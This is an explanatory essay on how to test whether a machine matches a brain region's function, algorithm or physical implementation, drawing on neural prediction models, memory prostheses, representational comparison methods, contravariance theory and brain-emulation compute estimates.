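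Suppose a neuron's response has a variance of 44 in a single showing, and the average over ten showings has a variance of 8. The predictable fraction of the average's variance is (80 − 44) / 72, or 0.5, and its square root is about 0.71. A perfect model would have a correlation of 0.71 with the averaged recording. A model with a correlation of 0.50 gets a normalised score of 0.50 / 0.71, which is also about 0.71. Squaring this score gives 0.5, so the model accounts for half of the predictable variation. Squaring the raw correlation would suggest only a quarter.

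The ceiling depends on the experiment as well as the neuron. With forty showings, the ceiling for this neuron would rise to 0.89, and the unchanged model's raw correlation would rise to 0.63. The calculation also treats all variation between showings as noise, though some of it may come from the animal's movement or alertness, which a specification might count as inputs.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this normalised score to test a network that predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched videos, with their heads held still but free to walk on a treadmill. They trained the network's shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas.

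The network has four parts. The first uses a camera's view of the eye to work out how the screen appears from the mouse's position. The second converts walking speed and pupil size into an estimate of the mouse's state. The core, by far the largest part, combines both outputs with the video to extract visual features that change over time. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's features at one point in the visual field.

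Wang and colleagues then froze the core and fitted the other three parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video for each. They tested the fitted networks on different natural videos and on kinds of stimulus not used in training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. On natural videos, the median normalised score passed 0.65 in every new mouse with less than 30 minutes of training video, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. On the striped patches, the score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, and the networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour.

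The network also reproduced properties that physiologists have measured for decades. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. For the 11 percent of neurons most selective for angle, the network's predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the mouse. The fitted weights also contained some information about anatomy, although the training used none. From the weights alone, a simple classifier assigned neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance.

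This is impressive generalisation, but it is still some way from an output match, because the predictions missed a good deal of what these neurons reliably do. Scores of 0.65 and 0.55 correspond to about 42 and 30 percent of the predictable variation. In another mouse, recorded over 14 sessions, the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, or about 34 to 58 percent.

The network's boundary also differs from the one a specification of the visual cortex would use. The network receives the video, so it has to stand in for the retina and the relay to the cortex as well as the cortex itself. It predicts the activity of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, in several layers of the cortex. Wang and colleagues did not single out the ones that send signals to the rest of the brain. They recorded with a microscope that detects the calcium entering active cells and took between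 six and seven images a second, which is far too slow to check a tolerance of a few milliseconds. They also acknowledge that the network covers only parts of the mouse's visual system during passive viewing.

Human brain scans raise a different difficulty, because some models already predict activity in a person's visual cortex as well as another person's brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that the best models equalled or beat the other brain in almost every visual region when the prediction used a weighted sum of the model's features. Quite different models did about equally well. They can't all be exact copies of the region's function, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that any one of them is.

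### Replacing the region

A model might predict most of a region's activity and still miss something that the rest of the brain needs. A direct test would be to silence the region, connect a machine to the fibres that enter and leave it, and see whether the animal behaves as before.

The closest attempts involve the hippocampus, which helps form new memories. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have developed a device that imitates one link inside it, from cells in area CA3 to cells in area CA1. Electrodes record the spikes in CA3, a model predicts the spikes that should follow in CA1, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 in that pattern. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* reports that the group had already tested the model by comparing its predictions with spikes recorded from CA1.

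The group first tested the device in rats. A rat pressed one of two levers, waited for up to 30 seconds, and then had to press the other one. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, rats with chemical damage to the link between CA3 and CA1 succeeded less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. With the device, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. This comes closest to a replacement, because the link had failed and the device restored the behaviour that depended on it. But the rat only had to remember which of two levers it had pressed. A device could pass this test by producing two patterns that the rest of the brain can tell apart, even if it would fail on the many other memories that the same link carries.

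*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a later paper, makes that worry more concrete. It reports that stimulation patterns from one rat improved memory in other rats. A pattern can evidently help an animal without reproducing that animal's own mapping from CA3 to CA1.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the method in eight people with epilepsy. Each patient saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay had to pick it out from four or five images. The team modelled the activity that accompanied correct answers and used the model to stimulate the hippocampus during the task. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports a 37 percent improvement over baseline. Random stimulation of the same strength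 and frequency did significantly worse, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, so the benefit did not come simply from adding current.

The next trial had more mixed results. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) studied 14 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. For each patient, the team prepared one fixed stimulation pattern per picture category (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles) instead of calculating the stimulation live. Patients received the stimulation while looking at some of the pictures, and about 15 to 75 minutes later they rated how familiar the pictures were.

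Stimulation with the pattern for the right category significantly improved memory, compared with no stimulation, in 9 of 67 combinations of patient and category, and worsened it in 5. The pattern for a wrong category improved memory in 7 and worsened it in 9. Most of the gains came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category. But each combination had an average of only six or seven pictures with the right pattern, so some of the significant changes could be due to chance. Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10 percent, so the trial would usually have missed a real effect.

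Even a large and reliable improvement would not show that a device had replaced the hippocampus. The patients still had their own hippocampus, and in the 2024 trial the device could stimulate through at most 16 channels. The memory score therefore measures the hippocampus and the device together. A hearing aid can similarly improve someone's hearing without replacing the ear. An exact replacement for a healthy region shouldn't improve memory, because it would send the same signals the region did.

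*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* states that a true prosthesis must both bypass the damage and replace the output of the hippocampus and associated memory regions. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory".

A convincing trial would begin by silencing the region and confirming that the animal can no longer do the tasks in the specification. Without this check, the machine could be credited with abilities the animal has without the region. The experimenter would then switch the machine on and check that all those abilities return, including any that depend on learning.

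Even this test could mislead, because the rest of the brain might adapt to a poor replacement. If other regions only adapted to an unfamiliar signal, the machine's FLOP/s would still be a fair estimate of the compute needed for the region's job, but if they took over some of that job, the estimate would be too low.

### Replacing the whole animal

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, propose an "embodied Turing test" that assesses a whole artificial animal rather than individual brain regions. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In the embodied version, the artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one does. The researchers want to direct AI research towards abilities that all animals share, which evolved over more than 500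 million years, and away from specialities such as language and board games.

If an artificial mouse passed the test, the FLOP/s it used would be enough to produce the mouse behaviour tested. This would avoid scaling up from the visual cortex to the rest of the mouse's brain, one of the most doubtful steps in the functional method. An estimate for humans would still require scaling up from mice.

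However, the test can't show that a machine matches a single region, because the artificial mouse need not divide its work as a real mouse does. It might have no component that corresponds to the visual cortex, or it might have a poor one and compensate with better planning or a better sense of touch. We couldn't tell from its total FLOP/s how much to assign to vision. In principle, even a vast table of stored responses could pass a purely behavioural test. The Transmitter's *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* reports that Nayebi would also require a model's internal activity to resemble the animal's.

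## Testing whether a machine uses the region's algorithm

Two machines with the same input-output function can still use different procedures, like the two ways of adding 285 to 437. Estimating how much compute the brain's own procedure needs therefore requires a match at the algorithmic level. Such a match would also make a functional match more credible, because no experiment covers every input, and a machine that follows the region's steps should produce the same outputs as the region on untested inputs.

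### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, regardless of hardware. The terms come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Computation and Cognition*, he treated the idea that the mind computes as a literal hypothesis, so he needed a way to tell whether a program and a person think by the same steps.

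That depends on what counts as a step. Every procedure is built from basic operations that the system can already do, and LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* calls the source of these the functional architecture. For example, two cash registers might both add column by column, but one looks up 5 + 7 in a stored table and the other counts up from 5. The registers are strongly equivalent if adding two digits is a basic operation, but they use different procedures if it isn't.

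Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, discusses several kinds of evidence for strong equivalence, most of which would work on a sealed cash register. One is how long different problems take. A register that counts takes far longer to add 285 than to add 12, while one that adds by columns takes only slightly longer. Another is the size of errors. A register that fails to carry will be wrong by 10 or 100, while one that miscounts will probably be wrong by one or two. If the register shows its intermediate results, those should also differ between the two methods. With people, psychologists can also check whether beliefs or knowledge change how a process runs. If they do, the process is probably not a basic operation.

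But behaviour alone may not be enough to choose between procedures. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the choice is impossible unless each kind of state in a computational model corresponds to a kind of brain state, so psychologists have to study the procedures and the brain together. This seems even clearer for a single region than for a whole person. A piece of visual cortex can't report how it reached an answer, and its processing time is hard to separate from that of the regions around it, so most of the evidence about its procedure has to come from recordings of its activity.

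### Comparing activity inside the machine and the region

Researchers usually compare one brain region with one layer of an artificial network, which is a set of units that work at the same stage. A unit in the network rarely has an obvious counterpart in the brain, so researchers need a method that doesn't require knowing the counterparts in advance. The two most common methods are linear predictivity and representational similarity analysis.

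Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of the network's units predict the brain's responses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* applied it to brain scans of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second video clips. The researchers ran the same clips through 47 networks and recorded the activity of up to 15 layers in each. They then fitted a formula for each point in the scan:

predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

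The u's are the activities of the layer's units, and the w's and b are numbers chosen to fit the person's responses to 1,000 of the clips. The researchers first compressed large layers to 5,919 numbers per clip. Because that is still far more numbers than clips, many sets of weights could fit the 1,000 clips perfectly but fail to predict responses to others. To avoid this, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They kept the layer that did best on the 1,000 clips, froze the weights and scored the predictions on the other 102.

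The formula is deliberately simple because a very flexible one could do the region's work itself. For example, a neuron might respond only to red squares. If a layer of the network has one unit for red things and another for squares, any weighted sum that rises with both units will also rise somewhat for a red circle, so it can't match the neuron exactly. The formula can predict the neuron exactly only if the network has already combined the two features, as it would in a unit that responds only to red squares.

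Representational similarity analysis needs no fitted weights. The researcher takes two clips or pictures, correlates the pattern of activity that one causes across the region with the pattern the other causes, and subtracts the result from 1. The answer is small if the region treats the pictures alike. After doing this for every pair of pictures, in the region and in the network, the researcher correlates the two lists of numbers. With three pictures and invented values, the lists might be:

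| Pair of pictures | Difference in the region | Difference in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.95, so the region and the layer group these pictures in much the same way. A set of 102 clips would give 5,151 pairs.

The two methods can give different results for the same network. If a layer contains 100 copies of the unit that detects wheels, wheels will dominate the differences between the layer's responses to pictures, and the similarity score will change. Linear prediction can compensate by giving each copy a smaller weight. The copies use more compute without changing the information the layer can pass on, so it is probably better to ignore them when judging the procedure.

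Both methods compare intermediate results, like the partial totals in two cash registers. Agreement rules out many procedures, but it doesn't show how either system got from one result to the next. This is a particular problem for a compute estimate, because the machine uses its FLOP between those results. If more stages match, in the same order, there are fewer ways the procedures could differ.

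### The NeuroAI Turing Test

It is hard to know how high a machine should score. Noise ceilings allow for variation in one animal's responses, but brains also differ, so even one monkey's visual cortex would not perfectly predict another's responses. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using inter-animal consistency, which is how well one animal's neural responses predict another's, as the standard. A machine passes if it resembles the animals as closely as they resemble each other.

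Their definition starts with any measure M of how far apart two sets of responses are. If Xᵢ stands for the responses of animal i and Xₘ for those of the model, there are two collections of distances:

animal to animal: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals

model to animal: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every animal

The model passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the two collections and the model's distances are not systematically larger on average. Feather and colleagues regard this comparison of internal activity as a test at Marr's algorithmic level. They also require a model of the whole animal to match the animal's behaviour.

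By this standard, some models are already close. The best networks reach about 90 percent of inter-animal consistency in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual cortex that responds to objects. The figure is similar for brain scans of people looking at natural pictures, and for the visual cortex of mice. Networks also come close in the medial entorhinal cortex, which helps rodents keep track of where they are. But in research on predicting how a scene will unfold, the best networks match the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys far less well than another animal does. There are also clear gaps for hearing and language.

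A pass is weaker evidence when the experiment is small, because the test is easier to pass. Three monkeys give only three pairs of animals and three model scores. A standard rank test could not reach the usual 5 percent threshold even if the model did worse in all three cases than any pair of monkeys. The result would then depend entirely on the comparison of averages, with only three numbers on each side.

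Poor data also lower the standard. If an experimenter records few neurons or shows few pictures, one animal's responses will predict another's badly, and a mediocre model may do just as well. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the measured consistency between animals as a lower bound. In the mouse visual cortex, an extrapolation suggested that consistency would approach a perfect score as the number of recorded neurons grew. A model at 90 percent of today's standard could therefore fall well short of a standard based on better data. The researchers reply that a model passing the test is a reason to collect data that are harder to match, which is sensible advice for experimenters. For someone judging a compute estimate, a pass shows only that this experiment could not distinguish the model from another animal.

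A model can predict one animal's neural responses better than another animal's responses do. The model may capture what the brains have in common without the peculiarities of any one of them, much as the average of many people's guesses can be better than most of the individual guesses.

### Different networks with the same score

Matching another brain does not seem to show that a network uses the brain's algorithm, because the networks that did so in *Only Brains Align with Brains* did not resemble one another. One of the best families, V-JEPA 2, learned by filling in missing parts of videos. Another, CLIP, learned to match pictures with text, and a third network learned to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The networks also differ in architecture. For most visual areas, several networks were so close to the best one that the difference could have come from which ten people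 were scanned.

The best networks could do as well as another person's brain on linear predictivity, but generally not on representational similarity. The average activity of nine people predicted a tenth person's activity substantially better than a single other person's did. That average may be the fairer standard for the networks, because averaging removes much of the measurement noise.

The researchers then looked for a test that could separate the equally good networks. They measured how closely the activity in one area of a person's brain resembled the activity in each of 19 visual areas in another person's. The primary visual cortex, or V1, should resemble other people's V1 most, nearby areas somewhat less and areas far along the visual pathway least. Each area had its own profile of similarities, which was very consistent from person to person. A network layer that works like V1 should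 have V1's profile.

All the networks did worse than another brain on this test, including those that had seemed equivalent to one. The V-JEPA networks had some of the highest scores for single areas but some of the least brain-like profiles. Their features predicted V1 about as well as they predicted later areas, which suggests that a single layer mixed simple and complex features that the brain separates more. These results are good evidence against a stage-by-stage match, but weaker evidence about the procedure within any one area, because a brain scan averages over many neurons and, in this experiment, over the whole length of a clip.

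A high score can also come from the parts of a computation that show up most strongly in the activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about the same inputs. The easy question required only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a much more complicated combination. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even on inputs it had not been trained on. Yet in the layer just before the answers, the easy question accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

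Representational similarity analysis was therefore misleading. The network that answered both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard questions looked less like each other than like networks that had learned only easier ones. Suppose the networks trained on hard questions were animals, and a network trained on easier ones was the model under test. By this measure, the model would resemble an animal more closely than another animal would, although it couldn't do what the animals do. A behavioural test would reveal the difference, but no such test is available for a region in the middle of the brain, because nobody has a complete list of what the region should be able to do.

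Part of the reason is that several natural procedures can compute a complicated function. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One procedure checks for "only the first" and "only the second", and answers yes if either is present. Another checks for "at least one" and "both", and subtracts the second result from the first. The first procedure's intermediate results are the same whether both inputs are on or both are off, while the second's are the same whichever single input is on. The two procedures always give the same answer, but neither set of intermediate results determines the other.

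Two animals might also differ in this way. Lampinen and colleagues therefore warn against treating all the activity in one brain that can't be predicted from another as noise. Some of it may be an important part of the computation that the two brains represent differently. In that case, there may be no single "brain's algorithm" for the machine to match, except at a level of description that covers both animals.

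Lampinen and colleagues also give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Every intermediate result looks meaningless to anyone without the key. The calculation is systematic, but comparing the computer's activity with an ordinary computer's would probably reveal nothing. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and there is no reason to think that brains work this way, but the example shows that a low score alone can't rule out a shared procedure.

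Changing the activity gives stronger evidence than only recording it. If an experimenter suppresses a feature in both the machine and the animal, and both then make the same mistakes, the feature probably plays the same part in each. But experimenters usually use analyses like those above to choose which features to suppress, so they may never test features that account for little of the variation. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, but for a brain region this meets the same difficulty as writing its specification.

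### Whether a hard task forces the same algorithm

If there were only one good way to recognise objects, a machine that did it well would have to use the brain's algorithm, and nobody would need to compare its activity with the brain's. Rosa Cao, the philosopher who doubts that a region has a uniquely correct description, proposed a weaker version of this idea with the Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins in 2024. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Many programs can tell a black picture from a white one, because checking any single pixel is enough, but far fewer can name 1,000 kinds of object from any angle and in any light.

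Cao and Yamins argued for this informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove mathematical versions of it for certain networks. (Aran Nayebi is also one of the researchers who proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test.) Each layer in these networks forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

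z = Wh + b, followed by max(z, 0)

Here h is the previous layer's output, and W and b are the weights and constants that the network learned.

Two networks, A and B, match linearly at a layer if a fixed set of weighted sums, plus constants, turns A's activity into B's for every input in the task without losing any information. They match unit by unit if each unit in A has its own partner in B with the same activity, apart from a change of scale. Yamins and Nayebi call these weak and strong alignment. The terms differ from Pylyshyn's weak and strong equivalence because both kinds of alignment compare internal activity.

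The theorem shows that, for a hard task, a linear match at two successive layers guarantees a unit-by-unit match for many of the units in the earlier layer, even though a linear match sounds much less demanding. For example, suppose A has units that compute x and y, while B has units that compute x + y and x − y. Before the ReLU they match linearly, because x and y can be recovered from their sum and difference. After the ReLU, A's outputs change slope where x or y crosses zero, and B's change slope where x + y or x − y crosses zero, so no weighted sum of B's outputs can change slope where A's do. If the next layer depends on all these outputs, the two networks can't match there, because matching at both layers would require their units to line up in the earlier one.

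A unit has this effect only if some inputs in the task push it above zero and others below, and if the next layer uses its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of such units with which a network of the same general design could do the task to a given accuracy. If A reaches that accuracy and has d units in the layer, then

share of A's units with an exact partner in B ≥ m / d

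The argument weakens quickly as a layer gains units the task doesn't need. If the task needs at least 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 percent of the layer's units must have exact partners. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still needs only 80, the argument guarantees exact partners for just 8 percent.

A linear match at two successive layers is a strong assumption. Another of the theorems assumes a linear match at only one late layer and shows that the match extends back towards the input. Using the late layer as a common target, Yamins and Nayebi show that the layer before it must match unit by unit. That layer then becomes the target for the one before it, and so on. Roughly, this works because a difference between the networks at an early layer would persist through every later step and still be there at the late layer. The theorem requires every layer involved to be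 minimal, meaning that none of its units is redundant. It also allows for exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being one.

Real networks match only approximately, and errors can grow on the way upstream. If e is the error at the late layer, L₁, L₂ and so on are limits on how much each step back can magnify it, and θ is the accuracy required of each matched unit, the theorem guarantees that

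share of matched units ≥ 1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × …)² / ((1 − θ)² × d)

For example, a layer might have 100 units, a required accuracy of 0.9, an error of 0.01, and steps that can each double the error. The formula then guarantees a match for about 90 percent of the units five layers upstream, but ten layers upstream it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these limits for real networks, so nobody can apply the formula to a brain recording.

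Some experiments on artificial networks fit the theory. When researchers trained several copies of a network like AlexNet from different random starting points, linear maps between the copies fit quite closely before each nonlinear step, less closely after it, and more closely again at the next layer. Ann Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of networks with feedback more similar but their weights more different. But both experiments compared artificial networks that already had a lot in common.

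### Whether brains meet the conditions

The theorem requires a close match at a late layer, which is doubtful for a brain and an image classifier. The experiments on error consistency found that people and classifiers fail on different pictures, which suggests that their final stages differ. A classifier's high accuracy doesn't establish that these stages match. If they differ, the theorem gives no reason to expect the earlier stages to match.

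Nobody has shown that large networks are minimal either. Yamins and Nayebi point out that having far more weights than necessary doesn't by itself make m much smaller than d, because d counts the units in one layer. They also note that larger language models keep improving with more data and compute, which suggests that much of the added capacity is useful. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure m. To estimate m, researchers could remove units from a layer, or retrain the network with narrower layers, until it could no longer do the task.

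The evidence for brains is weaker. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. Even if it does, a brain could be efficient at everything it does while using only some of its neurons for the task in the experiment. For instance, recordings from the visual cortex of mice contain signals about the animal's movement, and a classifier given still photographs has no information about that movement. A close linear match would require the classifier's layer to account for those signals, unless the experimenter removed them or held them constant.

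Architecture is another difficulty. The proofs cover networks of different widths and depths, and parts of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Yamins and Nayebi think similar results are likely for networks with feedback. But neurons send spikes, and their connections and energy supply limit what they can compute. Feather and colleagues call it an open question whether these constraints lead to a different best solution from the one an unconstrained network would find. If they do, two perfectly minimal systems could do the same hard task differently.

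Recent results on vision also seem to conflict with the principle. If harder tasks push networks towards the brain's solution, more capable networks should resemble the brain more. Linsley and colleagues found that this stopped being true on three benchmarks once networks reached human accuracy. *Only Brains Align with Brains* suggests that the newer networks improve by using procedures that are not brain-like. It also proposes that the earlier rise in similarity came from features that suit natural images in general, rather than from the steps critical to the task. These results suggest that the theorems' strict conditions don't hold for the machines someone would use in a compute estimate. They don't refute the theorems, which compare solutions to one task under those conditions, because the newer networks are larger and learned from different data.

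Yamins and Nayebi call convergence between brains and networks mathematically inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They say that minimality still needs testing, as does the possibility that training steers networks towards the rare exceptions. Their work makes it easier to believe that a close measured match reflects a shared procedure, but researchers still need to measure the match, even when the task is hard and the machine does it well.

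### Two ways to add on a clock

Even complete access to a machine's workings may not settle whether it uses the same algorithm as another machine. Modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, is an example. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Researchers have trained many small networks to add on clocks with other numbers of hours, such as 59, and examined every weight.

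Several of these networks represent each number as a point on a circle. They then combine the points in one of two ways, which researchers call the clock and the pizza. If n is the number of hours, the number a sits at

Eₐ = (cos(2πa/n), sin(2πa/n))

The clock circuit adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 are at 60 and 120 degrees from the top, which add up to 180 degrees, the position of 6. Computing the combined angle from the two points involves multiplication.

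The pizza circuit averages the two points, (Eₐ + E_b)/2, without multiplying one input by the other. The pairs 2 and 4 and 1 and 5 both add up to 6, and the point halfway between the numbers in each pair lies in the direction of 3 o'clock. The numbers 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, and their halfway point lies in the direction of 9 o'clock. All the pairs that make 6 therefore fall on the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line. The method fails for 12 and 6, because their halfway point is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. A network can handle such pairs by also using circles on which the numbers appear in a different order.

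Earlier researchers treated these as two different algorithms, and found both inside a single network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A machine could add numbers on a 91-hour clock by finding the sum's remainder for 7 and for 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both.

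The networks do something similar but less exact. The input to a typical neuron rises and falls as a wave when either number changes, so the neuron is active for one group of possible answers and silent for the rest. Neurons with waves of other frequencies are active for other groups. The network adds up the neurons' outputs, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every active neuron's group. This works even on a 59-hour clock, where the exact theorem can't be used to divide up the problem because 59 is prime.

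McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, including both the clock and the pizza designs. When they replaced the neurons' actual inputs with fitted waves, the networks generally still gave the right answers, although later layers in some designs needed more complicated waves. This result is good evidence that the shared description captures what the networks do. It also fits the contravariance principle, since modular addition is easy enough for networks of this size that different circuits can solve it.

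Whether the clock and pizza networks are strongly equivalent depends on the basic operations one chooses. They follow the same procedure if "find a group that contains the answer" counts as a single step, but not if the steps are additions and multiplications. Both descriptions are valid, but only the finer one can give a FLOP count.

Even in these tiny networks, the shared algorithm doesn't determine much of the compute needed. On a 59-hour clock, one simple design learns about 29 frequencies, while networks with more layers, or with a learned way of encoding the inputs, need only a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their mathematics also doesn't determine how many neurons a network needs for each frequency. One network could use 20 and another 400, and the second would need about 20 times as much compute in that layer to run the same abstract algorithm.

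Claims about the visual cortex are often at least this abstract. "Find edges, combine them into parts, and combine the parts into objects" could describe both the visual cortex and a convolutional network. The similarity may be real, but the description doesn't specify how many kinds of edge to look for, how many units to use for each, or how to combine them. The network's FLOP/s would depend on all three, so this kind of match gives no reason to think that the brain's version needs the same amount of computation.

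## How much physical detail a copy needs

A compute estimate based on copying a region's physical parts still requires deciding which parts to copy. This approach might seem safer than describing the region's algorithm, because anatomists can at least count neurons and synapses.

Strictly speaking, a match at the implementational level requires the same kinds of parts, so only living tissue could match a brain region and no computer ever would. What researchers usually have in mind is a program that keeps track of the parts and calculates how they affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examine what it would take to copy an entire human brain this way. In their terms, a simulation only has to produce the right outward results, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes. If x(t) is the state of the parts at time t and I is the input, the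 brain follows some rule f:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

An emulation has a state that corresponds one-to-one with the brain's and changes by the same rule. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error at the start can soon change everything that follows. But brains work despite a lot of random noise, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than that noise.

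Neither standard specifies what belongs in x. It could contain one number for the activity of each group of neurons, or the position of every molecule.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. Where they can put a price on a level, they multiply the number of items to track by the FLOP for each update and the number of updates per second. Five of their estimates for the human brain are:

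| What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents in each small piece of each neuron | 10¹⁵ pieces | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Chemical concentrations in each piece | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
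| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The total in the second row doesn't match the row's other figures. Updating every connection at every step would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith also flags this entry as inconsistent with the others. The discrepancy is a factor of ten, which hardly matters in a table whose first and last rows differ by a factor of 10²⁸. Of those 28 powers of ten, 12 come from the larger number of items, 3 from the extra computation per update, and 13 from the shorter time steps. The choice of time step therefore affects the total even more than the choice of parts.

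In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom asked the experts at a workshop in Oxford which level of detail an emulation would need. Most favoured something between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations, a range that covers a factor of ten million in compute. Carlsmith warns that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a representative sample. The experts were also considering a stricter task than most compute estimates do. An emulation of a particular person should keep that person's memories and skills, whereas a machine that only has to do what human brains can do could have different memories and skills.

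A coarse model can be accurate if finer details affect the large-scale behavior only through a few overall quantities. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, physicists can predict how a laser's beam grows and fades without tracking individual atoms. They can't do this for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances keep growing into large ones. A model of the brain might be able to leave out detail below the level of the synapse. Biologists have identified about 200 kinds of molecule that take part in changing a synapse's strength, but many of them may be backups for a few basic functions. If so, the model could replace the chemistry with a simple rule for the synapse's strength.

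Nobody has shown at what level additional physical detail stops mattering, or that there is such a level. Sandberg and Bostrom propose looking for it by simulating the same small circuit at several levels of detail and checking when the results begin to differ. Carlsmith narrows the search by pointing out that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can therefore leave out everything else in the cell. This treats each neuron as a very small brain region whose output the model must match.

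### The cost of one neuron

Carlsmith compares several models of how a neuron decides when to fire. He gives totals for the whole brain, and dividing them by its 10¹¹ neurons gives the cost of each:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in an artificial network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 100 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10⁴ |
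| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10⁶ |
| Deep network fitted to a simulated neuron | about 10⁷ | 1 millisecond | about 10¹⁰ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, uses equations to track the flow of electrically charged atoms through channels in a nerve cell's outer membrane. At the time, working out a single spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Eugene Izhikevich derived a much simpler model from these equations. It has two variables and doesn't represent the channels separately, but it keeps the overall pattern of the cell's behaviour.

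In a comparison Izhikevich published in 2004, his model reproduced 21 features of real neurons, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduced 19 and needed roughly a hundred times as much computation. The comparison may be unfair to the older model, because Izhikevich gave no credit for a feature when he couldn't find suitable settings within a reasonable time. Even so, including ion channels in a model may take far more computation to produce very similar spikes. Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require.

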